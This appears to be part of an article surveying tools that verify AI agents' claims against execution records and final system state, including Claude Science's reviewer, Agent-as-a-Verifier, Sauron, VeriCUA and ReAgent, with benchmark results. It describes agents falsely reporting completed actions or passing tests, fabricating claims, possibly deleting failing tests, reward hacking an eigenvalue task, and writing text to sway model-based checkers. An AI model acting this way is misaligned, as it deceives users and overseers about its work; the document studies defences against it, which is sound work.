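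A record can also be complete for one purpose and not for another. In the same system, a missing file counts as evidence only if the system saved the folder where the file would have been. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) requires a program to check every recorded call before the reviewer can conclude that an agent never used a tool. A search with no matches isn't enough, and neither is a shortened view of the log. Even if the agent never used the tool, it may have done the same thing another way. For example, before marking "I ran the tests" as contradicted, a reviewer should rule out a build command that runs them automatically.

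### The reviewer in Claude Science

Claude Science, a research tool Anthropic released in June 2026, has a built-in reviewer of this kind. According to Anthropic, it reads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the execution record. It runs after responses and periodically during long tasks, and users can request a review. Automatic review is on by default except on the cheaper Pro plan.

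The documentation lists examples of the faults it looks for:

- a result that Claude reports as computed when nothing ran
- a value that contradicts the file it came from
- a citation that doesn't support the claim, or a reference whose identifier leads to a different article
- an approved step that Claude didn't complete
- a conclusion that the method doesn't support.

Anthropic's product page *Claude Science (beta)* also lists figures that don't match their code among the problems the reviewer looks for. The reviewer should therefore be able to catch the missing test run and the wrong sales file in the invented example. It doesn't re-run analyses, so it couldn't tell whether the tests would pass. It also doesn't judge whether a method suited the research question.

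If the reviewer finds a problem, the user sees a card with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude reads the findings and uses its next message to correct the work or explain why a finding doesn't apply. Those explanations warrant scrutiny because they come from the agent whose work is in question. The reviewer reports problems instead of labelling every claim, so if a claim has no finding, the reviewer may have confirmed it or never examined it.

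Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure for this reviewer. It says in its documentation that the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors" and tells users to verify results before relying on them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses models to read agents' records and find cheating on tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each full transcript, along with information about the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. That page gives no accuracy figure either.

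### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a label

Agent-as-a-Verifier runs its own checks as well as reading the record. It works in five steps:

1. A model turns the agent's work into a graph of claims, with arrows showing which claims depend on which. Each recorded tool call becomes a claim tied to its log entry. The agent's statements become further claims, and the final claim is that the agent delivered what the task required.
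2. Another model lists the checks that each claim needs. For the final claim, it sees the task but not the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to something easier.
3. A critic attacks the list of checks.
4. Three more models propose a way to do each check, carry it out, and audit the evidence.
5. An ordinary program works out the verdict from fixed rules.

The critic looks for checks that could succeed when the claim is false and for checks that are too strict. Suppose the only check for "all tests pass" is that the test command finishes without an error. The critic could object that an agent might have deleted the failing tests, and the system would then also need to check that the test files are unchanged. A check that requires the exact words "42 tests passed" is too strict if the program prints "42 passed". The critic has up to four rounds, and if an objection still stands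 after the last one, the claim stays unverified.

A claim is verified if all its checks succeed, and refuted if conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory check fails. If some checks succeed and the others can't be run in the saved environment, the verdict is "partial". If a check crashes, the claim is unverified. The final claim stays unverified if its only support is the agent's record, even if that record looks good.

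The system's rule for intermediate claims differs from the definitions used here. Each intermediate claim takes the lowest status among its own checks and the claims it depends on, so a refuted premise makes the conclusion refuted too. But a false premise only removes support for a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. If the agent used the wrong file to conclude that sales rose in May, sales may still have risen, so "unverified" would be the better label. The system avoids this problem for the final claim by checking it independently.

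Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, by having it choose the best of five recorded attempts at each. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because on the others the attempts had all passed or all failed. The system chose a passing attempt for 30 of the 36. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores attempts from their transcripts, did so for 24 with the same model and about 28 in its best published set-up, which used a different model.

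The scoring may favour the new system. A task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt had passed, and a system with a few broad verdicts is likely to have more ties for first place than one with fine-grained scores. The test also gives no error rate for individual labels.

In two of the six tasks where the system failed, it verified a failed attempt because it had checked the agent's work against the agent's own output. In one of these, the agent had repaired a database, and the system used the repaired database as the standard for its checks. In two other tasks, the system rejected the only passing attempt because it read an instruction too literally. One instruction named three software packages, and the system rejected the attempt for also using a basic module that comes with the programming language. In the last two, the system couldn't run the decisive checks, so it labelled every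 attempt unverified.

Agents also solved more tasks when they could use the system while working: 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. However, agents attempted each task only once with the system and once without it. Runs with the system took about ten times as long, and the unaided agent didn't get the same amount of computation.

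### Exact values and interpretations

Sanayei and colleagues' reviewer, Sauron, decides whether an agent met each item on a task's checklist. It reads both the record and the final state of the agent's environment, such as saved reports and stored settings. In one example, an agent had to update a report on household spending. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data in the record gave $1,832.48, so the agent did not meet the item requiring the two totals to match.

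Sauron must support each verdict with smaller claims, each tied to a particular place in the record or the final state. A program checks exact claims, such as that the stored savings goal is $20,000. Claims that need interpretation, such as that the report attributes overspending to one-off purchases, go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron can't use a claim that the cited passage doesn't fully support.

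Sanayei and colleagues ran two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first used 2,586 checklist items from 100 personal-assistant tasks. People had judged about 30% of the items unmet, and the F1 scores measure how well each reviewer identified them. The second test used 637 pairs of runs, with a fault planted in one run of each pair. The faults included claiming actions the agent never took and failing to save changes.

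| Reviewer | Evidence besides the agent's final response | F1 for unmet items | Planted faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Record and final state | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the record | Record and final state | – | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the record | Record | – | 84% | 13% |

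The record helped the other reviewers, but they still missed many faults. Even with the full record, Gandalf and Autorubric did especially badly when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state.

If only 1% of an agent's claims were false and Sauron made errors at the same rates, about a third of its warnings would be right. The planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could write text to influence the model-based checks. The test doesn't show how well Sauron would resist an agent trained to exploit it.

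When Sanayei and colleagues had the model check exact values instead of a program, F1 didn't change, partly because claims about exact values were fairly rare in the test. The program might help more with a weaker model. Removing the separate check on interpretive claims lowered F1 by 0.03, and hiding the record lowered it by 0.15.

Most of Sauron's 65 remaining disagreements with the human labels were about what the checklist meant. In 48 of them, Sauron read the item more strictly than the annotators did. Sauron also has no "unverified" label. If it runs out of time or computation before deciding, it marks the item unmet and notes that evidence is missing. Anyone who uses the verdicts without the notes can't tell unverified items from contradicted ones.

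### Inspecting the machine itself

An agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Veritas* to explain why their system gives the final state of a database priority over the agent's messages. If no available evidence could show whether a requirement holds, the system marks it as unchecked.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. After the agent stops, VeriCUA works out what the task required, then looks for evidence in files, databases, settings and the current screen. It can use the agent's report of success to decide where to look, but not to confirm a requirement. It needs only one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, but two separate checks to reject it. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the task was done, VeriCUA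 abstains.

The test used three collections of tasks, on Android phones, desktop computers and scientific software. The two baselines were a model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and a script that a model wrote to check each task. This table shows how many failed runs each method wrongly approved, based on the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Failed runs | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA abstained |
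|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 41 | 6 (15%) | 8 (20%) | 3 (7%) | 18% |
| OSWorld | 201 | 56 (28%) | 52 (26%) | 28 (14%) | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 129 | 32 (25%) | 28 (22%) | 7 (5%) | 30% |

For AndroidWorld, these rates differ slightly from the published ones, which don't fit the paper's other figures.

Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from abstaining, which the baselines couldn't do. It approved fewer of the successful runs than the generated script did on OSWorld (71% against 78%) and ScienceBoard (60% against 73%). When it decided, it matched the reference label 89% to 95% of the time. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. In one, the agent had recorded three clips when the task asked for one video. Both baselines approved the run, but the phone's media database listed all three clips.

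On the AndroidWorld tasks, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it had access to files and databases. It wrongly approved three runs in each case.

Some of VeriCUA's apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, which came from each collection's own checking programs. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs that VeriCUA approved but the labels marked as failed had succeeded. In a separate set of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA disagreed with the official label on 81. A model from another family judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the label on 20, and was inconclusive on the other 10.

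### A human audit of research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports, but records of their steps are often hard to obtain. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied five commercial agents and one open one. Most of the commercial agents offered no structured log, so the researchers rebuilt the steps from what the companies' web pages displayed. An automatic evaluator then split each run into actions and claims and checked the claims against the pages the agent had retrieved.

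Two annotators audited the evaluator on 20 runs containing about 8,800 actions and claims. They worked independently at first and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83. In the first round, they found problems with how the evaluator handled 71% of these items, and most of the problems were serious. They checked the whole process, so the problems could include lost text and badly split claims as well as wrong labels. The share fell to about 46% after the researchers revised the evaluator's instructions, and to about 4% after another revision, with only minor problems remaining.

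The 4% may be too low for new runs, because the researchers seem to have measured the improvement on the same 20 runs they used to revise the instructions. The first figure still shows that an unchecked evaluator can be wrong about most of a record, even if its design looks sensible.

Zhan and colleagues then applied the evaluator to 100 questions chosen because they tended to cause errors. It labelled 10% to 15% of the agents' claims "fabrication", which they define as a claim that the evidence in the recorded run doesn't support. But some of these claims could have had a source if the web page didn't display everything the agent had read, so "unverified" would be a safer label.

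### What running the work again can establish

Reading the record and re-running the code answer different questions.

| Claim | What the record can establish | What a new run can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests." | Whether the agent ran them, if the record is complete | Nothing about what the agent did earlier |
| "All tests pass." | The result of the last recorded run, for the code as it was then | The result for the delivered code |
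| "The figure comes from sales.csv." | Which file the script loaded | Whether the script and that file produce the same figure |
| "Our new method raised accuracy to 90%." | Which number the program printed | Whether the program produces that number again |

Neither kind of evidence fully settles the last claim, because the program may not use the method the agent describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined this problem in 188 code collections from AutoSOTA, a system that automates machine-learning research. Most of the collections included reports. They couldn't check 92 of the collections, usually because data or trained models were missing. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the other 96, but in eight of those 33 it was inconsistent with the report.

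In one case, a report credited an improvement to one way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different technique. Reading the code wasn't enough either, because only 25 of the 68 collections whose code was consistent with the report reproduced the reported numbers.

Shen and colleagues built a reviewer, ReAgent, that reads the code and then tries to run the experiments. It had to judge whether the code matched the report and whether the numbers were reproducible, and it got both right for 70.8% of the collections. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, got both right for 35.4% with the same underlying model. For comparison, by the study's counts, a program that always answered "the code matches, but the numbers aren't reproducible" would have been right for 43 of the 96 collections, or 45%.

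A failed attempt to re-run an experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the claim. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained 30.66. It could run only the final evaluation, because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent therefore labelled the result "blocked" rather than "mismatched", which correspond to "unverified" and "contradicted". The accuracy figures don't measure how well ReAgent distinguishes the two, because the scoring counted both as "not supported".

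A reviewer can also run tests beyond the agent's own. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to write a faster function for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and its code passed the official checks. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried the code on 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer didn't satisfy the equation given in the task. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test without solving the task. It could equally be a rounding error, since some of that matrix's entries were more than 10²³ times larger than others. But the agent's own record showed the same kind of failure in a late stress test, and running the delivered code showed that the agent hadn't fixed it.
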